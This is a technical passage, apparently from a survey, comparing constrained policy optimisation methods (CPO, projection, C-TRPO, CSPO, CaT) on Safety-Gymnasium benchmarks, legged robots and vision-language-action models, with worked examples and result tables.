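where μ scales the step to fit the trust region. The expression in brackets is the gradient of return minus λ times cost, the same combination that PPO-Lagrangian uses. CPO therefore also puts a price on cost, but it calculates a new price at every update and then discards it.

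A stored multiplier changes more slowly. At a cost of 27, with a step size of 0.05, it would rise by only 0.1 per update, while CPO's multiplier would jump straight to 1.06. If the cost then falls to 20, CPO's multiplier drops to zero at once, but the stored one takes many updates to come down.

The two methods' multipliers agree at the constrained optimum, where no small step can raise return without raising cost. In the earlier example with a single measure of risk, return rises by 2 points per unit of cost at the limit, so both methods arrive at λ = 2.

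CPO's lack of memory also has a drawback. Its penalty weight stays at zero until a single step could reach the limit, so the policy approaches the limit without slowing down. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) gives this and noise in the estimated cost advantages as the two reasons why CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it.

Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a stored multiplier that used the same kind of trust region. Their simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a narrow zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tasks. The stored multiplier usually met the limit by the end of training but often corrected too much or too little before then. For example, the four-legged Ant roughly met its limit until it learned to run at about the 350th update. The penalty needed to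 restrain it then rose faster than the stored multiplier could, and the cost spiked.

Fixed penalties did worse on the same task. With a weight of 1, the Ant accumulated very high costs, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### What weakens the guarantee

Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that would keep every policy feasible, provided training starts from a feasible one. It subtracts a safety allowance that grows with the size of the policy change. With discount factors near 1 this allowance is so large that the policy would hardly move, so CPO replaces it with the trust region and accepts a weaker guarantee:

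new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

The number ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound rules out nothing in this case.

CPO estimates the new policy's cost in states that the old policy visited, which introduces an error that the bound allows for. P3O shares this source of error. Tangri and Calliess describe such estimates as first-order approximations. These estimates match the true values and slopes at the current policy but can become inaccurate as the policy moves away from it.

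The bound also assumes that the program solves this estimated problem exactly, which is impractical for a neural network. The practical algorithm therefore adds further approximations:

- It treats return and cost as straight lines, and the trust region as an ellipse.
- It never computes H⁻¹ in full. For 4,096 connection weights alone, H would have nearly 17 million entries, so the program approximates the products it needs.
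- It works from a limited batch of episodes, so g, b and J_C all contain noise.

Before accepting a step, CPO shortens it until the estimated cost meets the limit. This check catches errors from the straight-line approximation, but it uses the same stored episodes, so it can't detect when those episodes are unrepresentative.

As a further precaution, Achiam and colleagues recommend adding to the cost a learned prediction of the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, and applying the limit to the sum. In their tests, this almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Other methods put a similar early danger signal in the reward.

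### Projecting the policy back

CPO weighs reward and cost in one calculation. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) instead takes an ordinary TRPO step, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost meets the limit.

In the two-parameter example, starting from a cost of 23, the first step is again 0.8 in speed and 0.6 in steering. The projection then cuts speed to 0.4 and leaves steering unchanged. The predicted cost is 25, as with CPO, but the gain in return is 3.40 instead of 4.35, because the method doesn't use the room this frees in the trust region to increase steering.

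Projection has the advantage when the policy is far over the limit. At a cost of 32, it lowers speed by 1.4 and raises steering by 0.6, and the predicted cost is exactly 25, so the robot keeps improving its steering while it recovers. This step is 1.52 long, well outside the trust region, where the straight-line prediction is less reliable, so the paper's error bound grows with the size of the violation.

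"Nearest" can mean the smallest change in action probabilities or in parameters. The algorithm is sure to stay at the constrained optimum once it gets there only if it uses the first measure. With the second, it can settle on a policy that a small step could still improve, where the gradients of return and cost don't line up. In the paper's experiments, measuring distance by parameters satisfied the constraints better, while using probabilities gave steadier rewards.

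Yang and colleagues report that projection-based CPO averaged 3.5 times fewer violations and about 15% more reward than earlier methods across four tasks. Belouadah and colleagues did not reproduce the reward advantage in a later test. On Ant, projection-based CPO earned a reward of 1,729 with a cost of 18.5, while CPO earned 3,056 with a cost of 19.6. On Humanoid, projection-based CPO earned 4,706 with a cost of 14.7, while CPO earned 6,213 with a cost of 18.3.

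Two related methods avoid the matrix H. FOCOPS first works out the ideal new probability of each action, by multiplying its old probability by

exp((reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / T)

and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. It then trains the network to match them. In the vase example, λ = 3 and T = 5 raise the ideal probability of swinging wide from 50% to 60%.

CUP, from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), first updates the policy to increase reward, then projects it back toward policies that satisfy the safety constraint. The constraint includes a term that grows with the size of the policy change, so a larger update has to leave more room below the limit. In the settings that Belouadah and colleagues list, FOCOPS and CUP both have a multiplier with a starting value and a learning rate, so both combine projection with a penalty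 weight that carries over between updates.

In *CAPO*, a short abstract, Liu, Mohit and Easwaran (2026) propose computing the reward step first, checking with a second-order approximation whether it would break the cost limit, and changing its direction only if it would. They report improvements in performance and safety but give no figures.

### Reshaping the trust region

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf's algorithm, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance. To the usual change in action probabilities it adds β times a second term, which for small steps is approximately

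(predicted change in cost)² / (2 × margin)

The margin is how far the current cost is below the limit. A predicted cost increase of 1 unit adds 0.05 to the trust-region distance when the margin is 10, and 0.5 when the margin is 1. The trust region therefore narrows in the direction of higher cost as the policy nears the limit, but the policy can still move freely in directions that don't affect cost.

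The methods choose these steps from a cost of 23 in the two-parameter example:

| Method | Predicted cost | Gain in return |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, which ignores cost | 27 | 5.00 |
| CPO | 25 | 4.35 |
| Projection | 25 | 3.40 |
| C-TRPO, β = 1 | 23.46 | 3.19 |

C-TRPO gives up some return in this update but keeps most of its margin. As β approaches zero, its step approaches CPO's.

The extra term changes how training reaches the best policy but leaves the objective unchanged. IP3O's incentive, by contrast, moves the best policy to a cost below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients, stays feasible if it starts feasible and reaches the best feasible return. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a sufficiently flexible class of policies.

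Errors in the estimated cost can still push the policy's cost over the limit. C-TRPO then minimises cost alone and resumes learning from reward only when the cost falls to 80% of the limit (20 for a limit of 25). Without this delay, a policy that starts over the limit can get stuck at the edge of the feasible set.

Milosevic and colleagues trained ten methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO finished within the limit and earned about as much reward as the leading methods, while CPO and CUP finished above the limit. They also measured cost regret, the total amount by which each policy exceeds the limit during training. C-TRPO's regret was similar to that of projection-based CPO and notably lower than that of the high-return methods. P3O had the lowest regret, but it finished far below the limit and earned less reward. In theory, P3O's best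 policy is exactly at the limit, so the gap probably comes from its settings or incomplete training.

### Nine tasks under one limit

Belouadah and colleagues ran the widest recent comparison, testing twelve methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. One of the twelve was their own CSPO, the multiplier method that divides its correction by the steepness of the constraint. They did not test IP3O.

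Each method had five runs per task. The figures below cover five of the twelve methods and are averages of the middle half of the results over the last 100 of 500 training rounds. The cost is in brackets after the return.

| Task | CSPO | PPO with multiplier | PID multiplier | C-TRPO | Logarithmic barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,124 (26.6) |
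| Humanoid, speed limit | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 5,451 (15.9) | 6,270 (30.4) |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,749 (15.3) | 1,826 (23.8) |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,597 (23.2) | 186 (27.1) |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) | 68.2 (16.5) | 45.3 (25.6) |
| Point, goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.4 (27.5) |
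| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.9 (28.6) |
| Car, goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.4 (27.1) |
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.65 (34.8) | 1.13 (34.7) |

Of these five methods, only CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. On eight of them, it also had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit.

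On the Point robot's goal task, several methods earned competitive returns but exceeded the cost limit. The barrier method came within half a point of CSPO's return, but at a cost of 27.5. CPO earned 22.6 at a cost of 26.9, and projection-based CPO earned 19.8 at a cost of 27.1. FOCOPS did badly on both measures, with a return of 15.6 and a cost of 30.8. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, came closest to CSPO, earning 23.1 at a cost of 24.3. The 95% confidence intervals for the two methods' returns overlap, so this task doesn't clearly show which earns more.

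The order reverses on HalfCheetah, where FOCOPS earned the best return, 2,871, at a cost of 20.3. C-TRPO earned 37% more than CSPO at almost the same cost. PID control and EPO, a method with a learned penalty, also earned more than CSPO within the limit. The paper's statement that CSPO consistently achieves the best returns on the speed-limited tasks is therefore too strong.

The results don't favour either family as a whole. C-TRPO met the limit on all five speed-limited tasks but exceeded it on three of the four navigation tasks. CPO stayed well within the limit on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded it on Hopper and three of the navigation tasks. Methods that restrict the update must predict a policy's cost before running it, and the random layouts in navigation make cost estimates noisier. This may explain the pattern, but the experiments don't test it.

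### How often and how long policies are unsafe

A final average doesn't show what happened earlier in training, so Belouadah and colleagues propose three further measures:

- *Violation frequency* is the share of training rounds with an average cost above the limit, not counting the first 30% of training.
- *Time to safety* is the number of rounds from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
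- *Reward preservation* is the return after the recovery divided by the return before it. A value of 1 means that the policy lost nothing.

On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS finished with a cost safely below 25, but its violations during training lasted 36 rounds on average, or more than 700,000 simulated steps. The average was 8 rounds for CSPO and 3 for APPO. The paper also reports 117 violations for FOCOPS and 40 for CSPO.

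CSPO recovered fastest on six of the nine tasks, though often by less than one round. On the Point robot's goal task it took 3.1 rounds, against 4.1 for APPO and 7.1 for PPO with a multiplier. APPO was faster on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. CSPO also didn't always have the fewest violations. On Humanoid it had 101, against 36 for CUP.

The published recovery figures cover six methods, all of which use a multiplier in some form. They leave out CPO, projection-based CPO and C-TRPO, so they can't show whether restricting each update leads to faster recovery than using a stored multiplier.

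Each measure can also mislead. Time to safety doesn't account for severity, so ten rounds at a cost of 26 look worse than one round at 125. Cost regret reverses that order, scoring the mild violations 10 and the severe one 100. Leaving out the first 30% of training hides the period when a new policy is likely to be most dangerous, which would matter on a physical robot. Reward preservation fails when returns are close to zero or negative. If a robot's return improves from −2 to −1 during recovery, the ratio is 0.5, which looks like a loss of half the reward. This affects the Car robot's button task, where most methods earned less than 1 point.

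### Why published rankings disagree

Nearly every comparison in this section comes from researchers testing their own method, and in each case that method did well. An algorithm often does worse in other researchers' experiments, as projection-based CPO did. Spoor and colleagues proposed no new algorithm in their study of Lagrangian methods, but they compared only versions of the multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming tested standard algorithms from both families, but they also proposed their own method.

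Unequal tuning is a likely cause of the disagreement. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's correction factor to 0.85 for the speed-limited tasks and 0.3 for navigation, while P3O and the logarithmic barrier each had one penalty setting for all nine tasks. They also tested a version of CSPO that adjusts the factor automatically, which controlled cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently earn more reward.

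PID control's performance can depend heavily on its settings. It was among the best methods on Ant and HalfCheetah, but on the Point robot's goal task it earned less than a third as much reward as an ordinary multiplier. These tests, like Spoor and colleagues', used a single setting for all tasks, so the poor result is weak evidence against PID control itself.

Averages over several tasks can also hide violations. In Belouadah and colleagues' results, C-TRPO's mean cost over nine tasks is 22.9, which is within the limit, but its cost is above 28 on three of them. Low costs on the speed-limited tasks offset the violations in navigation. Milosevic and colleagues' conclusion that C-TRPO is safe at the end of training is also based on an average over both kinds of task, so it does not necessarily contradict these figures.

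Comparing returns at different costs is misleading even when every method has had the same tuning. In the worked example, one policy has a return of 72.96 at a cost of 24, and another has a return of 76.96 at a cost of 26. Both lie on the same curve, so neither algorithm is better at turning risk into reward, but the second looks 5% better if only returns are reported. A strict cut-off at a cost of 25 overcorrects by disqualifying the second policy. On the Car robot's goal task, PPO with a multiplier earned 27.7 at a cost of 26.8 and CSPO earned 27.1 at a cost of 24.0, and these could also be two points on one curve.

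Researchers could settle such cases by training each method at several cost limits and plotting its return against the cost it actually reached. If one method's curve lies above another's at every cost, it gets more return from the same amount of risk. Belouadah and colleagues varied the limit for CSPO on the Point robot's goal task, and CSPO adapted well, but they show no matching curves for the other methods.

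## Evidence from physical robots and vision-language-action models

The benchmark tasks compared so far have one cost and one limit. A real walking robot must avoid many things at once, such as overloading a motor, hitting its own legs or slipping, and engineers usually give each its own penalty weight. Researchers working on legged robots have tested whether limits can replace those weights.

### Limits in physical units

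In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained walking controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing 11 to 135 kg. The reward had only three terms, for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They expressed all other requirements as eleven constraints.

Some of the constraints limit how often an event happens. For example, the cost is 1 on any step when something other than a foot touches the ground, so a limit of 0.025 allows this on 2.5% of steps. Others limit the average of a quantity, such as the speed at which the feet slide, which is limited to 0.2 m/s. An engineer can take several of these limits from the robot's specification, although Kim and colleagues chose the ones for sliding and unwanted body motion after looking at training logs.

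The training method modifies the logarithmic barrier so that it can start from a policy that breaks the limits. While the policy is over a limit, the program uses a temporary limit just above the policy's current measured value. For example, if body contact happens on 30% of steps, the temporary limit is 30.05%. The barrier pushes the measured value down, and the program lowers the temporary limit with it until it reaches the real one.

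To compare the tuning work, Kim and colleagues began with a robot that earned reward only for speed and low torque. It bumped its body, slid its feet and didn't trot. They corrected these faults once with penalty weights and once with limits:

| | Rounds of tuning | Body contact | Foot sliding | Feet out of rhythm | Speed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | | 32% | 1.10 m/s | 50% | 0.94 |
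| Penalty weights | 9 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 3% | 0.87 |
| Limits | 3 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% | 0.92 |

With weights, the engineer raised the contact penalty from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. The engineer raised the sliding penalty the same way, but 10,000 slowed the robot down, so the engineer went back to 1,000. Adding a penalty for the wrong rhythm then increased sliding from 0.09 to 0.12 m/s. With limits, adding the rhythm constraint also increased sliding, from 0.05 to 0.09 m/s, but it stayed below the 0.1 m/s limit. This is only one scenario, and the method's inventors designed it. An experienced engineer might also need fewer than nine rounds.

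Constraints also carried over to another robot better than reward terms did. Kim and colleagues used settings tuned for Raibo, a four-legged robot, to train Anymal C, which is twice as heavy, with only an automatic correction for its mass. The controller trained with constraints followed commands about as well as Raibo's did. The controller trained on twelve reward terms followed them poorly and held the robot's hips far from the intended posture, because the size of each reward term had changed with the robot's body.

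Two of the seven robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked over stairs, slippery hills and loose planks without further training. During 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo's joints were outside their permitted angles 0.7% of the time, above their speed limit 0.1% of the time and above their torque limit 0.2% of the time. Each kind of violation was allowed up to 2.5% of the time. Torque violations were twice as frequent as in simulation, where the figure was 0.1%, but still totaled only about 3 seconds per joint.

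The simulated results also match the behavior expected from the penalty functions. A controller trained with P3O, whose penalty starts at the limit, finished with a sliding speed of exactly 0.2 m/s, which was the limit. A controller trained with the barrier finished at 0.15 m/s, leaving a margin. Making the barrier ten times steeper removed the margin and raised unwanted body motion to 0.45 m/s, above its limit of 0.35 m/s.

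### Violations that put future reward at risk

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replaced the barrier with a simpler incentive. The name stands for Constraints as Terminations. Each violation gives the robot a chance of losing all the reward it could still earn, and the chance grows with the size of the violation:

δ = p × (violation / largest recent violation)

The fraction can't exceed 1, and p is the highest probability the designer allows for that constraint. If the robot breaks several constraints at once, only the largest δ counts.

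Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton metres and reaches 3.6, the largest recent violation is 1.2 newton metres, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125. The program multiplies the reward for this step and all later ones by 0.875, which has the same effect on average as restarting the simulation with probability 0.125. If the robot's expected remaining reward was 40 points, it falls by 5. If the joint stays at the same torque for ten steps, about 26% of the later reward is left.

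Doubling every reward also doubles what a robot loses by violating a constraint, so the balance between task and safety doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, whereas with a fixed penalty it does. The incentive requires rewards that can't be negative. If a robot's expected reward were negative, it would gain by violating a constraint, just as some robots gain by crashing early.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and hard footfalls. For the other constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot could explore first. In simulation, with a four-legged robot called Solo-12 on flat ground, two versions without this gradual start earned nothing. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other kept p at 1 throughout. An untrained robot always breaks some of the more than 60 constraints, so in these versions it never got any reward to learn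 from. CaT earned 683 points and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while P3O earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. However, Chane-Sane and colleagues tested their own adaptation of P3O, and Kim and colleagues' P3O controller kept its torque within the limit.

The tests on the physical Solo-12 covered four separately trained policies per method, with ten attempts at each obstacle. External cameras tracked the robot's position so that the program could supply the height of the surrounding ground.

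| | Success with a speed reward | Over the torque limit | Success with a speed constraint | Over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

In the last two columns, following the commanded speed is itself a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s. The robot with the speed reward often did not climb the stairs sideways. The robot with the speed constraint climbed them twice as often, but it also exceeded its torque limit more.

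The torque limit is in physical units, but the designer can't specify how often the robot may exceed it. After training, that rate depends on p and the rewards at stake. In this respect, CaT is closer to a penalty than to a constrained problem with a limit d.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) also defines the whole task through constraints and uses Lagrange multipliers to set their weights. With this method, Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs, learned to stand up, a task that was hard to teach with hand-designed rewards. According to the paper, some tasks don't fit this form and would need rewards as well. Standing up fits because the task is complete once the robot reaches the right pose. A racing robot has to keep getting faster, and a constraint gives it no incentive to improve once the constraint is met.

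Limits haven't replaced hand-set weights in the field. *HORIZON* and *Shape Your Body*, the two 2026 papers on legged robots described earlier, still use long lists of these weights. Other incentives have also worked on physical robots, including CBF-RL on a humanoid, and PPO-EAL and SLAC in manipulation.

### SafeVLA and costs for large pretrained models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, explain that most of these models learn by imitation. Training raises the probability of the actions in recorded demonstrations, without using rewards or penalties. If every demonstration goes smoothly, the training data contain no examples of what a collision leads to.

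The resulting models often behave unsafely. In tests on the *ForesightSafety-VLA* benchmark (2026), 6% to 12% of runs succeeded unsafely and 15% to 37% failed unsafely, depending on the model.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the problem as a CMDP. They define the safety requirements, deliberately bring out unsafe behaviour, train the model under constraints and then test it on difficult cases. Bringing out unsafe behaviour makes it common enough in training for the multiplier to respond to it.

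*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists the hazards in Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks, as corners, blind spots, fragile objects, dangerous equipment and critical points. Unsafe events add to a cost, which is weighted by a Lagrange multiplier during fine-tuning.

*SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of violations and a 3.85% increase in task success. The first figure is relative, so it doesn't show how much cost remained or whether any episode was free of violations.

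### Training in imagined episodes

SafeVLA's training still requires the robot to have accidents, though only in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) has the policy practice in a world model, a network that predicts what the camera would see after a given action. The world model is a video generator with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,500 simulated episodes for each group of four tasks. Half of these episodes contain a collision.

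The policy, a VLA model with 7 billion parameters, proposes eight control steps at a time. The world model generates the next eight frames, the policy responds to the last of them, and so on until the end of the episode. Two smaller networks then score the result:

- A success classifier looks at each predicted frame and estimates whether the robot has completed the task. The episode's reward is the average over all frames.
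- A safety network estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step, based on the current scene and the proposed actions. The episode's cost is the average of the 16 highest probabilities.

Averaging only the highest probabilities keeps a long episode from masking a short collision. If contact is certain for 8 of 240 steps and impossible in the rest, the average over all steps is about 0.03, but the average of the highest 16 probabilities is 0.5. SafeDojo's limit is 0.2, so only the second average would exceed it.

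### Normalising reward and cost separately

SafeDojo updates the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that doesn't need a value network. SafeDojo runs a group of 16 episodes from the same starting point. Each episode's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

To include safety, SafeDojo follows an earlier method called Constrained GRPO. It normalises reward and cost separately, then subtracts the cost advantage, multiplied by η, from the reward advantage. The simplest alternative would be to subtract the weighted cost from the reward and then normalise the combined score.

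The difference is visible with four episodes and a weight of 1 in both methods. The rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the costs average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Episode | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky success | 0.8 | 0.15 | +0.73 | 0 |
| Careful success | 0.8 | 0.05 | +1.21 | +2 |
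| Risky failure | 0.4 | 0.15 | −1.21 | −2 |
| Careful failure | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.73 | 0 |

The risky success has a combined score of 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65. The average score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.206, which gives an advantage of 0.73. If reward and cost are normalised separately, both are one standard deviation above average for this success, so they cancel.

If the program combines rewards and costs first, the cost has little influence simply because costs vary less than rewards in this group. Making the risky success neutral would require a cost weight of 4. Doubling all rewards would raise that weight to 8 but wouldn't change the last column.

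Separate normalisation can also exaggerate small differences. If the four costs were each 0.0015 or 0.0005, the last column would be almost the same, although all four episodes would be very safe. If every episode in a group has the same collision, all the cost advantages are zero, so the costs do not steer the update away from the collision, however large η is.

The multiplier follows the usual rule, rising by 0.05 times the excess over the limit. With an average cost of 0.3, it would rise by only 0.005 per update. SafeDojo trains for just 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters a lot. On one simulated task, safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, 48% with 0.3 and 26% with 0.6. Letting the multiplier adapt instead of fixing it at 0.3 raised safe success only from 46% to 48% but lowered task success from 68% to 60%.

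SafeDojo uses the best of these starting values, 0.2. At that value, the risky success in the example still has an advantage of +0.8, compared with +1.2 for the careful success. Training reinforces both, but the careful one more strongly.

### Results in simulation and on a real arm

*SafeDojo* compares seven methods on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks from *VLSA* (2025) in which a robot arm moves objects around an obstacle. All seven methods were trained on Level I, where the obstacle is near the target object. At Level II, the obstacle is farther away but in the arm's path. Safe success means completing the task without touching the obstacle. The collision-free columns are averages of the published figures for the 16 tasks at each level.

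| Method | Task success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Collision-free, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Collision-free, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS, a safety filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| PPO, reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 43.3% | 70.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
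| WMPO, world model, reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
| WoVR, world model, reward only | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 44.0% | 74.3% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

SafeDojo outperformed SafeVLA at Level I mostly because it completed more tasks. The two avoided collisions about equally often, and about 17% of each one's successes involved a contact.

The comparison between PPO and SafeVLA is better evidence about the incentive itself, because both start from the same model and complete about the same number of tasks. Adding the constraint raised the share of collision-free episodes by ten percentage points at Level I and by about five at Level II.

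The trials on physical robots used Franka arms with a box in the way. They covered five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster and stacking blocks, with ten trials per task for each method.

| Method | Successes in 50 trials | Successes without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10 | 5 |
| AEGIS | 9 | 8 |
| PPO | 18 | 7 |
| SafeVLA | 20 | 18 |
| WMPO | 26 | 9 |
| WoVR | 33 | 11 |
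| SafeDojo | 38 | 35 |

These results bear on a dispute about whether VLA models need separate safety training. *ForesightSafety-VLA* found that more capable models were also safer. Unsafe failures made up 29% of all failures for one of the stronger models and 54% for a weaker one. The paper concludes that safety is better understood as part of general competence than as a constraint added afterwards. On the real tasks here, however, greater competence didn't prevent contact with the box. WoVR, which was trained without a cost signal, completed far more tasks than SafeVLA but touched the box in two thirds of its successes, compared with a tenth for SafeVLA.

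*VLSA* objects that reinforcement learning makes safety only a soft goal, with nothing to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. It proposes AEGIS, a safety filter based on control barrier functions. In simulation, AEGIS had the fewest collisions at both levels, which supports part of this argument, but it also had the lowest task success. *SafeDojo* argues that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration, which are impractical in open environments.

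SafeDojo's large lead on the real arm is harder to interpret. The paper advises caution because there were few trials. SafeDojo and WMPO also trained a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR trained one for each group of tasks. This difference favours SafeDojo over WoVR, but it can't explain why SafeDojo had 35 safe successes and WMPO had 9.

### Costs judged from camera images

SafeVLA and SafeDojo learn from collisions that a simulator records. Tayal and Nambi's ShieldVLA instead estimates danger from images. A separate vision-language model rates each camera frame on several factors, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to manoeuvre. ShieldVLA adds up the ratings with hand-set weights and calibrates the total against a single label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened.

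This saves a lot of labelling but makes the labels crude. If a robot drives safely for 199 frames and hits a chair in the 200th, all 200 frames count as unsafe in the calibration. The individual ratings have to separate the harmless frames from the dangerous one.

Tayal and Nambi also argue that penalising expected cost everywhere makes the policy too cautious and still allows occasional serious violations. Their critic estimates whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. If the critic predicts that it can, the update uses only task reward; otherwise, the update ignores task reward and pushes the action toward safety. A Lagrange multiplier still sets the strength of this push. If the critic misses a hazard, the policy learns from task reward alone in that state.

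Tayal and Nambi report 57% less cumulative cost than SafeVLA and a success rate 0.13 higher across five navigation and manipulation environments. They present safety as an experimental result rather than a guarantee because the critic inherits errors from limited data and from the model that rates the images.

### What carries over to new conditions

A cost measured in simulation covers only what the simulator models, and hardware tests often check even less. Kim and colleagues could verify only three of their eleven constraints on Raibo, because the robot can sense its joint angles, speeds and torques but can't directly sense contacts, such as its thigh touching a rock. Chane-Sane and colleagues reported only torque violations on Solo-12. In the Franka trials, a run counted as safe if the arm didn't touch the box, even if it hit something else. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that its yes-or-no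 collision labels also don't record how forceful a contact was or how close the arm came to one.

The legged-robot researchers rely mainly on varying the simulator. Kim and colleagues randomised sensor noise, motor friction, ground friction and delays, so that a policy had to meet its limits under many conditions. The low violation rates on Raibo and Solo-12 suggest that this works for joint limits, but they do not provide comparable evidence for unmeasured contacts.

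A learned cost model adds the risk that the policy will exploit the model's errors. If the model can't detect contact behind the gripper, movements that brush an obstacle there score well, and training makes them more common. SafeDojo tested its cost model on imagined episodes that the model hadn't trained on. Given one step with contact and one without, the model ranked the contact step as more dangerous 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. This is a good result, but the test didn't cover movements that a policy has learned specifically to get a low predicted cost.

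Running the finished policy in the real simulator is a better test. On the task used to compare starting values, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, yet the arm touched the obstacle in 28% of simulator episodes. Those episodes averaged about 31 steps of contact. If each had at least 16, a perfect safety network would have given an average cost of 0.28, over the limit. Some of those episodes may have had fewer than 16, and errors in the world model could also explain part of the gap between 0.101 and 0.28. According to the paper, meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in use.

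Even with accurate costs, a policy that meets its limit in training may exceed it in a new setting. *SafeVLA* reports that its learned constraints remained effective in unfamiliar scenes and tasks, and Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's performance declined only gradually when they disturbed the camera images. None of the methods trained on Level II of SafeLIBERO, so it can be used to compare them. SafeVLA's advantage over imitation in safe success was 6 percentage points at both levels. SafeDojo's advantage fell from 14 points at Level I to 6 at Level II, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often than SafeVLA.

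However, Level II is a mild test. The model trained only by imitation had fewer collisions there than at Level I, so the new obstacle positions were, if anything, easier to avoid. None of these experiments changed the weight of the objects, the friction of the gripper or the behaviour of people nearby.
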